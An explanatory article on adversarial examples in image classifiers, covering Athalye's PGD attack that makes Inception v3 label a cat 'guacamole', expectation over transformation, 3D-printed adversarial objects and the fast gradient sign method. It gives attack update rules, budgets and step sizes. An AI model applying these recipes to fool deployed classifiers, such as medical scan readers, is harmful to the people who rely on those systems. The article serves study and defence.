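# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: how a cat becomes guacamole, why ImageNet models are vulnerable, and what this means for medical diagnosis

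## What an image classifier computes and what an adversarial example is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat". Most modern ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye altered a photograph of a tabby cat until a widely used network labelled it "guacamole". A classifier that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased is the same kind of program with fewer labels, and developers build many such classifiers from networks first trained on everyday photographs.

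### From pixels to a label

Those photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. It held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, but "ImageNet model" nearly always means one trained on the smaller set described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). That set has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered candidates from Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.

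Each picture in this task carries exactly one label, even if a cat is sitting next to a bowl of dip. The classes also vary widely in how specific they are. Dog breeds make up 120 of them, so a network has to learn small differences in fur and ears to tell the breeds apart, while all guacamole falls into a single class.

Athalye's target was Inception v3, a network designed for the ImageNet task and described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015). It takes a grid of 299 × 299 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each layer multiplies small patches of numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The grid shrinks along the way while the count of numbers at each position grows, from 149 × 149 positions with 32 numbers each after the first layer to 8 × 8 positions with 2,048 numbers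 each near the end. The network then reduces these to a single list of 2,048 numbers, and a last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of that list, one for each class. These sums are the classes' raw scores, called logits. Inception v3 has fewer than 25 million weights and gets its top label wrong on 21.2% of unaltered validation images.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), where zₖ is the logit of class k. For example, a network with three classes might produce logits of 4 for tabby cat, 2 for lynx and 0 for guacamole. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label is the class with the highest probability, here tabby cat. The probabilities depend only on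 the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Calling 0.867 a probability requires some caution, because it is the output of a formula and nobody has checked that the network is right 87% of the time when it produces that figure. The probabilities also sum to 1 for any picture, and there is no option for "none of these", so an ImageNet model will still classify a chest X-ray as one of its thousand classes.

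### Images as points

Thinking of an image as a point in space makes an attack easier to follow. An image of 299 × 299 pixels, with three color values per pixel, is a list of 268,203 numbers. Just as a list of three numbers gives a point in a room, this list gives a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Every possible image of that size, including television static, is a point in this space, and altering an image moves its point.

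How far a change moves an image depends on how distance is measured. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An image of three grey pixels, each with one value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can illustrate both. Suppose a toy classifier computes a score by subtracting the first value, the second value and 0.05 from the third value, and returns "cat" whenever the score is above zero.

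| Image | Pixel values | L∞ from original | L2 from original | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | cat |
| First change | 0.53, 0.20, 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 | not cat |
| Second change | 0.54, 0.16, 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | cat |

Both altered images are the same L∞ distance from the original, but only the first has crossed the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's label changes. The second is farther from the original in Euclidean distance, but the classifier still labels it a cat because its pixels changed in the wrong direction to cross the boundary. In the toy case, the boundary is a flat plane where the score is zero. In a network with a thousand classes, the boundary between cat and guacamole lies where those two logits tie and no other logit is higher. Because the network has dozens of layers,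 this boundary need not be flat.

The gap between L2 and L∞ distance can widen as images grow. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each value in steps of 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that anything finer is lost, so a classifier should not respond to it. If all 268,203 values shift by one such step, the L∞ distance is 0.004, about as small as a storable change can be. The L2 distance is about 2.03, roughly twice what it would be if a single value went from fully black to fully white.

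### The loss and its two gradients

Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a picture. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture with one correct label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.14 for the label "tabby cat" and 4.1 for "guacamole". The loss approaches zero as the label's probability approaches 1.

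A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation, giving the rate at which the result changes when that number goes up a little. Szegedy and colleagues show that the slope of the loss for the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus 1, and for every other logit it is the probability of that logit's class. With tabby cat as the correct label, the slopes are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, so raising the cat logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer towards the first to convert these slopes into slopes for everything earlier in the network.

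Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The pictures stay fixed while each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of pictures. Training Inception v3 involved 100 passes through its training set.

An attacker extends the same calculation one step further back, to the pixels, and keeps the weights fixed. This gives the input gradient, which consists of 268,203 slopes, one for each pixel value. The attacker uses these slopes to work out which values to raise and which to lower, either to increase the loss on the correct label or to decrease the loss on a particular wrong label. In the three-pixel toy, the slopes of the score are −1, −1 and +1 for every image, so brightening the first pixel and darkening the third lowered the score. Athalye's code loads the trained weights once and then gives the optimiser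 only the image to adjust.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that most defence papers on images use. An image x′ is an adversarial example if it is within a small distance ε of a natural image x and the classifier gets x′ wrong. Many papers also require that the classifier got x right. The difference between the two images is the adversarial perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. Measured in L∞ distance, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 0.01. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), a theoretical paper on how much data robust learning requires, still treats L∞ distance as a standard choice for images.

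The definition has a gap because "wrong" implies a correct label for x′, and nobody has labelled x′. Researchers use the label of x, assuming that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class. This is why the change must be imperceptible in so many papers. If a person cannot tell the two images apart, the label of x safely applies to x′ and the mistake is clearly the classifier's.

Imperceptibility is therefore a useful condition, but it need not be part of the definition. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* because they wanted to test whether adversarial examples also influence people, and requiring imperceptibility would rule that out by definition. Their perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, about an eighth of the range. The changes were visible, but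 someone with time to look would still name the right animal. The images did shift answers when 38 volunteers saw them for about a fifteenth of a second.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object on different grounds. They find no consistent definition in the literature and define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a clean image. For example, someone restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. They argue that real attackers seldom need to hide their changes, and that most defences against tiny perturbations address no specific threat. Carlini and colleagues agree that the small-budget setting is highly limited, but defend it because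 it is precise enough to measure and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. The narrow definition is the right one for studying why a classifier labels a picture of a cat "guacamole", since the mistake is puzzling only if the picture looks unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues are more convincing on who would actually bother to attack a classifier.

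An attacker who wants to succeed will change the image as much as the budget allows, to push it as far into the wrong class as possible. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, identifies the idea that attackers must make the smallest possible change as the main misconception about such attacks. The smallest change that works is a good measure of how sensitive a model is.

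Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "guacamole" for the cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. If the classifier has only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because each image has only one wrong label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may be able to submit images, sometimes only a limited number, and see the labels or probabilities the model returns. As Biggio and Roli note, even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs and that its inputs are pixels, and so has a fair idea of the training data. That is often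 enough to train a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, and build the attack on it in the hope that the real model will fail in the same way. Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less.

### How the phenomenon came to light

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone tried it on photographs. Biggio and Roli trace the first studies to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, worked on spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. A spammer could get past such a filter by disguising a few words typical of spam and adding a few typical of legitimate mail. Starting with the words of largest weight kept the number of changes small, so the message stayed readable.

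For some years, researchers hoped that more complicated, nonlinear models would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, but their attack was suited to linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) instead followed the gradient of the classifier's score and got past nonlinear models, including neural networks. They aimed well beyond the decision boundary because a defender can catch files that barely cross it by slightly adjusting the threshold. When the attacker could not see the model, they trained a surrogate on similar data.

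Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found much the same thing without an attacker in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its classification. The altered pictures looked like the originals, although by the same account the researchers had expected the background or the object's shape to change.

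"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a method that takes an image x and a wrong label l and seeks the smallest perturbation r, measured by L2 distance, that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a deep network, so the researchers used a gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise c times the size of r plus the loss on label l. They searched for a value of c at which the network's label changed to l. They tested the method on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and printed a random selection of the altered images, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file's pixel values. The method worked on every sample they tried, and they named the altered images "adversarial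 examples".

Random changes are far less harmful than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the networks used to create them.

The most consequential finding was that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, a tendency now called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different design on the first half, and a third network, which shared one of those designs, on the second. They then altered test digits until one of the first-half networks got all of them wrong. The third network, which had been trained on entirely different images, got 5.9%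 of them wrong. This effect was small, since the error rate was 2.4% with random noise of about the same size and 2.1% on clean digits, but it grew quickly with larger perturbations. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the third network failed on 43% of the altered digits, against 2.7% for noise, and the other first-half network failed on 98%. These were small networks classifying digits, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet models. The results are still evidence against the idea that an adversarial example is a quirk of a single network's training run.

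## How an attack turns a cat into guacamole

Athalye published the guacamole attack in 2017 as a program readers could download and run. It is a white-box, targeted attack on Inception v3. Athalye arbitrarily chose guacamole, class 924 in ImageNet, as the target label. The program starts with a photograph of a tabby cat (class 281) and shrinks and crops it to 299 × 299 pixels. Inception v3 labels this image correctly before the attack. The perturbation budget is 2/255 of the full range, so a pixel value of 128 in an ordinary image file can end up anywhere from 126 to 130.

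### The two-line loop

The attack starts with a copy of the cat, x̂, and repeats two operations on it a hundred times:

1. x̂ ← x̂ + α · ∇ log P(guacamole | x̂)
2. x̂ ← clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε)

The first line is the gradient step. P(guacamole | x̂) is the probability the network assigns to "guacamole" for the current picture, x̂. The symbol ∇ denotes the input gradient, which here is the slope of the logarithm of that probability with respect to each pixel value. The program multiplies each slope by the step size α, 0.1, and adds the result to the corresponding pixel value. Raising log P(guacamole) is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss on the label "guacamole", so the code can use an ordinary training optimiser.

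The second line enforces the budget. A pixel value that starts at 0.500 can range from about 0.492 to 0.508. If the gradient step pushes it to 0.520, clipping sets it back to 0.508. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a pure white pixel can only get darker. Moving a point that has left a permitted region to the nearest point inside it is called projection, so the whole procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

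Without the gradient, there would be too many possible pictures to search. Within the budget, each value has up to five options that an image file can store, so the number of possible pictures has more than 187,000 digits. One backward pass through the network gives a useful direction for changing all 268,203 values, and the whole attack needs only a hundred passes.

Athalye's program prints the loss every ten steps. Undoing the logarithm, with P = exp(−loss), gives the guacamole probability.

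| Step | Loss on "guacamole" | Probability of guacamole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.189 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.580 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.0322 | 96.8% |
| 50 | 0.0160 | 98.4% |
| 70 | 0.0118 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 0.00887 | 99.1% |

An even split among 1,000 classes would give guacamole a probability of 0.1%, and at step 10 it has fifteen times that. By step 20 it has more than half of the total probability, so the network labels the image guacamole. At step 100, the other 999 labels, including tabby cat, share less than 1%.

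Nearly all of the change happens in the first thirty steps, partly because the loss flattens. Its slope with respect to the guacamole logit is −0.985 at step 10 but only −0.009 at step 100, and the pixel slopes shrink roughly in proportion, so later steps move the picture much less. Clipping also stops any value that has reached the edge of its range from going further.

Athalye describes the final picture as visually indistinguishable from the original. The program stores pixel values as decimals and never rounds them to the steps of an image file, so saving the picture in the usual way would slightly alter the perturbation. But rounding is generally not much of an obstacle. Carlini and Wagner (2017) made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit raises an even value by one step, or 1/255 of the full range, and lowers an odd value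 by the same amount, so the attacker cannot choose the direction of the change.

### The version most papers use

Most papers replace the raw gradient in the first line with its sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the untargeted attack as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss on the correct label y, Π is the projection back into the budget, and "sign" turns every positive slope into +1 and every negative slope into −1. For a targeted attack, y becomes the target label and the plus before α becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants the loss to fall.

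The two versions handle small slopes differently. Suppose three pixel values have slopes of 0.05, −0.002 and 0.0001. A raw gradient step with α = 0.1 changes them by 0.005, −0.0002 and 0.00001, so only the first moves noticeably. A sign step with α = 1/255 changes all three by 0.0039, the second downwards and the others upwards. Sign steps suit an L∞ budget, which caps each value separately, so changing one value by the maximum doesn't reduce how much the others can change. They also stay the same size when the loss flattens out.

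Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point inside the budget rather than at the clean picture. Following slopes uphill isn't guaranteed to reach the highest point, so they tested whether the attack's success depends on luck. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of ten pictures, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. For each picture, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the same box, and their directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so many different perturbations worked about equally well.

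From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, will find much better adversarial examples than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. The experiment used small pictures, so it is weaker evidence about networks the size of Inception v3. As recently as 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* described PGD as "arguably the most widely used" first-order attack and the standard benchmark for defences. Researchers also use PGD against classifiers of medical scans.

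A successful run proves that the network can be fooled, because anyone with the network can give it the picture and check the label. A failed run is much weaker evidence that the network can't be fooled, since the step size may have been wrong, the run may have been too short, or a different attack might have worked.

### How far the cat moved

The altered cat image is at most 0.0078 from the original in L∞ distance. Its L2 distance is at most (2/255) × √268,203, or about 4.1, which it reaches if all 268,203 values change by the full 2/255. The L2 figure is hard to interpret without another distance to compare it with.

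The size of the change can be compared with the distance between two random images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that if every value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected squared distance between two images is D/6, where D is the number of values and 1/6 is the average squared difference between two such values. For Inception v3's input, this gives a distance of √(268,203/6), or about 211, so the attack moved the cat image less than 2% of that distance. The image size cancels out, so a budget of 2/255 would give the same percentage for a thumbnail.

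But uniformly random images look like television static. Photographs have large areas of similar color and fewer extreme values, so they should lie closer together. We can roughly estimate the distance between them from figures that programmers use to prepare images for networks. In *Document origin of preprocessing mean / std*, pmeier (2020) measured these figures for the software library PyTorch and found that pixel values within ImageNet pictures have an average standard deviation of about 0.22 in each color. If two unrelated photographs vary independently by that much around the same average, the expected squared difference per value is 2 × 0.22², or 0.097. Over 268,203 values, that gives an L2 distance of about 161.

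This estimate is probably low, because it ignores that some photographs are darker or bluer overall than others. It also assumes that unrelated photographs have no layout in common, though two might both have a bright sky at the top. Neither matters much here. The attack moved the cat photograph by at most about a fortieth of the distance between two typical photographs.

The typical distance could still mislead, since the attacker needs only one nearby picture of guacamole, and the nearest may be much closer than the average. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes, for each picture's nearest neighbour with a different label. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the closest such pair in the training set was 0.180 apart in L∞ distance. Between test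 and training pictures, the minimum was 0.224. The smaller distance is about 23 times the budget in the guacamole attack.

Two pictures with an L∞ distance of 0.180 can still look alike, because one mismatched pixel is enough to produce that distance. Still, a minimum distance of 0.180 means that the small box of pictures around each photograph, within which the attacker has to stay, contains no photograph from another class in that collection. The figure is a minimum over many pairs and isn't specific to cats and guacamole, but it makes a chance near-match between photographs an unlikely explanation.

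Yang and colleagues also prove that classes this far apart can, in principle, be told apart robustly. Suppose pictures in different classes are always at least 2r apart. A rule that gives each picture the label of the nearest picture in the known set will then label all of them correctly, even after any change smaller than r. With a separation of 0.180, r is 0.09, more than eleven times the largest change Athalye allowed. The proof covers only a known set of pictures and does not provide a way to train a network that also does well on new ones. Still, it places the problem in what Inception v3 learned, since the photographs in different classes are far enough apart for a robust rule to exist.

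So the cat image reaches the region that the network labels guacamole without coming near any picture of guacamole. If the attacker had moved it a fortieth of the way in a straight line towards a typical guacamole photograph, the result would be a blend of 97.5% cat and 2.5% guacamole, perhaps with a faint green tint. The actual perturbation is nothing like that. Most adversarial perturbations look like faint, featureless noise. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) ask how there can be a guacamole image next to any cat image, and why the perturbation doesn't "look green and mushy".

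Shamir and colleagues blame part of the confusion on a drawing common in papers and talks. It shows two clusters of dots on a flat page, one for each class, separated by a curved line, and an attack pushes a dot across the line towards the other cluster. In that drawing, a cat picture that becomes "guacamole" must move closer to the guacamole photographs. With real images, the cat is very far from all of those photographs, yet very close to the line between the classes.

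Guacamole is only one possible target. As Salvatore and colleagues put it, any image in a standard network is close to any other class, so an explanation has to show how a thousand class regions can all pass close to the same cat.

### Rotation, zoom and paper

The attack no longer worked when Athalye rotated the guacamole cat by π/8 radians (22.5 degrees). *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), an announcement by Athalye's research group, labsix, shows the cat slightly rotated and again labelled "tabby cat".

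OpenAI researchers found an even more fragile case. They perturbed a cat picture so that Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but zooming in by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top label again. In a picture 299 pixels wide, that zoom shifts each edge by about a third of a pixel.

Rotating or zooming a picture keeps its content but recomputes its pixels. The new grid rarely lines up with the old one, so the software fills each position by copying or blending nearby values. A cat's ear spans many pixels and stays recognizable, but a perturbation that raises one pixel by two steps and lowers the next by two can lose much of its pattern. What remains reaches the network at slightly different pixel positions.

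Printing and photographing a picture is a harsher test, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already tried on Inception v3 in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed clean and adversarial pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out each picture. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images.

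They compared three attacks. The "fast" attack takes a single sign step as large as the budget allows. The basic iterative attack takes many small sign steps away from the correct label, clipping after each one. The least-likely-class attack takes similar steps towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the clean picture, which makes it the most similar of the three to the guacamole attack. They also measured how often printing and photographing a picture undid the attack. Among pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when adversarial, the destruction rate is the share it classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

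| Attack and budget | Adversarial files, correct | Adversarial photos, correct | Clean photos, correct | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Fast, 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative, 2/255 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
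| Least likely class, 2/255 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 82.1% |

The least-likely-class attack did the most damage to digital files but the least to pictures that were printed and photographed. At a budget of 16/255, it left the network with 1% accuracy on the files but 60% on the photographs. The cruder single-step attack lost almost none of its effect when the pictures were printed and photographed. At Athalye's budget of 2/255, the network classified photographs of least-likely-class pictures almost as accurately as photographs of clean ones. The gap was three percentage points, or about three pictures out of 102, which is too small to show that the attack survived.

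Kurakin and colleagues expected an attacker to do better by choosing the pictures, so they ran a second set of experiments using only pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and got wrong with at least 80% confidence when adversarial. At 16/255, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast attack, as expected, but rose to 60% for the basic iterative attack and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They attribute the increases to the way iterative attacks often reach very high confidence, through subtle combinations of pixel values that a camera cannot preserve.

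Tests with simpler distortions support the same conclusion. On 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. Changing the brightness shifts neighbouring pixels together, while blur averages them, which weakens a pattern that depends on their differences.

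These experiments showed that a perturbation can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, even when the attacker doesn't plan for either step. But the pages were flat, the viewing conditions were fairly favorable, and any wrong label counted as a success, not just the one the attacker wanted. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a few of their printouts on a phone app that ran a different network, and saw correct labels change to wrong ones, but they gave no success rate.

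Some researchers concluded from these failures that a moving car should be fairly safe if a slight turn of the camera ruins an attack. Athalye's group cites one such paper, *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*, by Lu and colleagues (2017). But the attacks that failed had been optimised without accounting for camera turns, so their failure did not show that an attack designed to survive turns would fail too.

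### Averaging over transformations

The guacamole loop looks for a picture that works in exactly one position, so it has no reason to find one that works in others. Expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye and three co-authors introduced, puts the changes of position into the calculation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations T, such as all rotations between −45 and 45 degrees, and then solves

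maximise 𝔼ₜ∼ᴛ [ log P(guacamole | t(x̂)) ], with every value of x̂ within ε of x

Here t is one transformation drawn at random from T, t(x̂) is the picture after that transformation, and 𝔼 is the average over all such draws. The attacker still has to produce a single picture, x̂, but it now has to score well on average over the whole range of transformations.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are infinitely many angles, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a small random sample of angles gives a usable estimate of the gradient. At each step, Athalye's program draws ten random angles, rotates the current picture by each one, runs the ten rotated pictures through Inception v3 and averages their losses. Each pixel in a rotated picture is computed from known pixels in the original, so backpropagation can carry the gradient back through the network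 and then through the rotation. The program then takes one gradient step on the unrotated picture and clips it as before.

This task is harder, so Athalye gave the attack a larger budget (8/255), a larger step size (0.2) and more steps (300). With ten versions per step, this comes to 3,000 passes through the network, compared with 100 for the simple attack. The average loss was 0.080 at step 50 and 0.0023 at step 300, which correspond to typical guacamole probabilities of about 92% and 99.8%. Between steps 200 and 250, the loss rose from 0.0035 to 0.0066, as one would expect when each step uses a new set of ten angles. When Athalye rotated the finished picture by the same 22.5 degrees that had defeated the first attack, the network still labelled it guacamole with high confidence.

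The larger budget allows an L2 distance of up to 16.2, which is four times the previous limit and about a tenth of the estimated distance between unrelated photographs. The second cat is therefore a slightly weaker example of the puzzle, though it is still far from a picture of guacamole.

OpenAI used the same approach to fix its desktop-computer cat. Its researchers first averaged over random changes of scale and obtained a picture that worked at every scale they wanted, even when they changed only the cat's pixels. They then added rotations, shifts, noise and changes in overall brightness, and again found a single picture that worked under all of them.

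Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, tested the method on a larger scale. They replaced the fixed budget with a penalty, so that the attack maximises

𝔼ₜ∼ᴛ [ log P(target | t(x̂)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x̂)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB is a way of coding color in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The constant λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalized. Measuring the change after the transformation makes sense because a viewer or classifier will receive the transformed image.

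"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of the attack on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each with a random target label. The transformations covered scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, small changes in brightness, added noise, and any shift that kept the picture in the frame. Across 1,000 random transformations of each attacked image, Inception v3 returned the target label 96.4% of the time on average, and the correct label only 0.9% of the time. Without the attack, it labelled 70.0% of the transformed images correctly. Because the test used random targets and a thousand different photographs, it also rules out the possibility that the attack worked on Athalye's cat only because of a lucky choice of image and target.

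A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of these pictures were visibly altered, although a person would still recognise the original object. The method offers no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen range, and no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value. Within these limits, the method defeats defences that randomly rotate, resize or otherwise alter a picture before classifying it, because an attacker who knows about the random step can average over the possible alterations.

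### The turtle and the baseball

A solid object is harder to attack than a printed page because each viewpoint hides some parts and distorts others. Athalye and colleagues changed only the object's texture, the pattern of colors on its surface, and not its shape. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, every pixel in the rendered view is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. The full view is therefore Mx + b, where x is the texture and M and b depend on the pose. Backpropagation works through this formula as it does through a rotation, so the attack can treat rendering as one more transformation to average over.

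They first tried this in simulation, with ten digital models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and 20 random target labels for each. Over 100 random poses per texture, the network gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average. Results varied much more than for flat pictures, and some textures had low success rates. The changes were also about a hundred times larger on the group's measure of color difference per pixel.

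Then they had two objects made by a commercial color 3D printer: a turtle with the randomly chosen target "rifle" and a baseball with the randomly chosen target "espresso". The printer reproduced colors poorly and inconsistently, so the attack also averaged over color errors, along with camera noise and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. The classifier labeled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time. The group took 100 photographs of each adversarial object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

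| Object | Target label | Labelled as target | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

labsix's announcement was more generous, describing the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso at every angle. The counts do not support that, least of all for the baseball. They do show that the failures of the first guacamole cat came from the way Athalye had built it, and that an attacker with full access to the network can plan for a moving camera. Two objects and one classifier are a small sample, and the experimenters chose the viewpoints themselves, so 82% and 59% are better read as a demonstration than as success rates to expect elsewhere.

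Even when the attack missed its target, the network seldom gave the right answer, and its mistakes were not random. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The network often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

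## Why many tiny pixel changes can cross a decision boundary

The guacamole attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.0078, so no single change can explain the new label. But the attack could change 268,203 values, and a neural network consists largely of sums, in which many small changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues based the best-known explanation of adversarial examples on this effect. Their explanation accounts for much of what attackers see, but not for why some classifiers are vulnerable and others aren't. Later explanations rely more on where the training pictures lie in image space.

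### How small changes add up

Take the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Its score for an image x is w·x, where w is the list of weights. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η, and the attacker wants this change to be as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Each pixel contributes its own product, so the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time, raising those with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. Every product is then positive. The perturbation is η = ε · sign(w), and the score rises by

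w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Reversing every sign in η lowers the score by the same amount. The three-pixel toy classifier had weights of −1, −1 and +1, so ‖w‖₁ is 3 and a budget of 0.04 can lower the score by 0.12. That takes the original picture from 0.05 to −0.07, well past the boundary.

With three pixels, this is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose instead that a linear classifier reads images of the size Inception v3 takes, which have 268,203 values, and that its weights all have the same size, m, but some are positive and some negative. With a budget of 2/255, the aligned perturbation changes the score by 268,203 × (2/255) × m, or about 2,104m. If the attacker picks each sign at random, about half the products raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. A sum of n random terms of size εm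 is typically about εm√n, which here is about 4.1m. The aligned change is about 518 times larger, although both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount and would look equally faint.

Random noise does so little harm because random pixel shifts almost never line up with the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits while randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 0.25. An aligned attack of the same size still fooled it on 86.2% of test digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise, because the random shifts had produced hardly any examples like the attack.

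### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is more than one weighted sum, but its parts are close to linear. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and passes positive ones through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, a network of ReLUs is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Designers favor such parts because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this leaves networks open to the attack that works on linear classifiers, so they treated the loss as linear near the image:

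L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η

Here the input gradient g takes the place of the weights. By the same reasoning, the best perturbation within the budget is η = ε · sign(g), and the loss should rise by about ε‖g‖₁. They named this the fast gradient sign method. It requires one backward pass, and it is the single-step "fast" attack that Kurakin and colleagues later used to make images that they printed and photographed.

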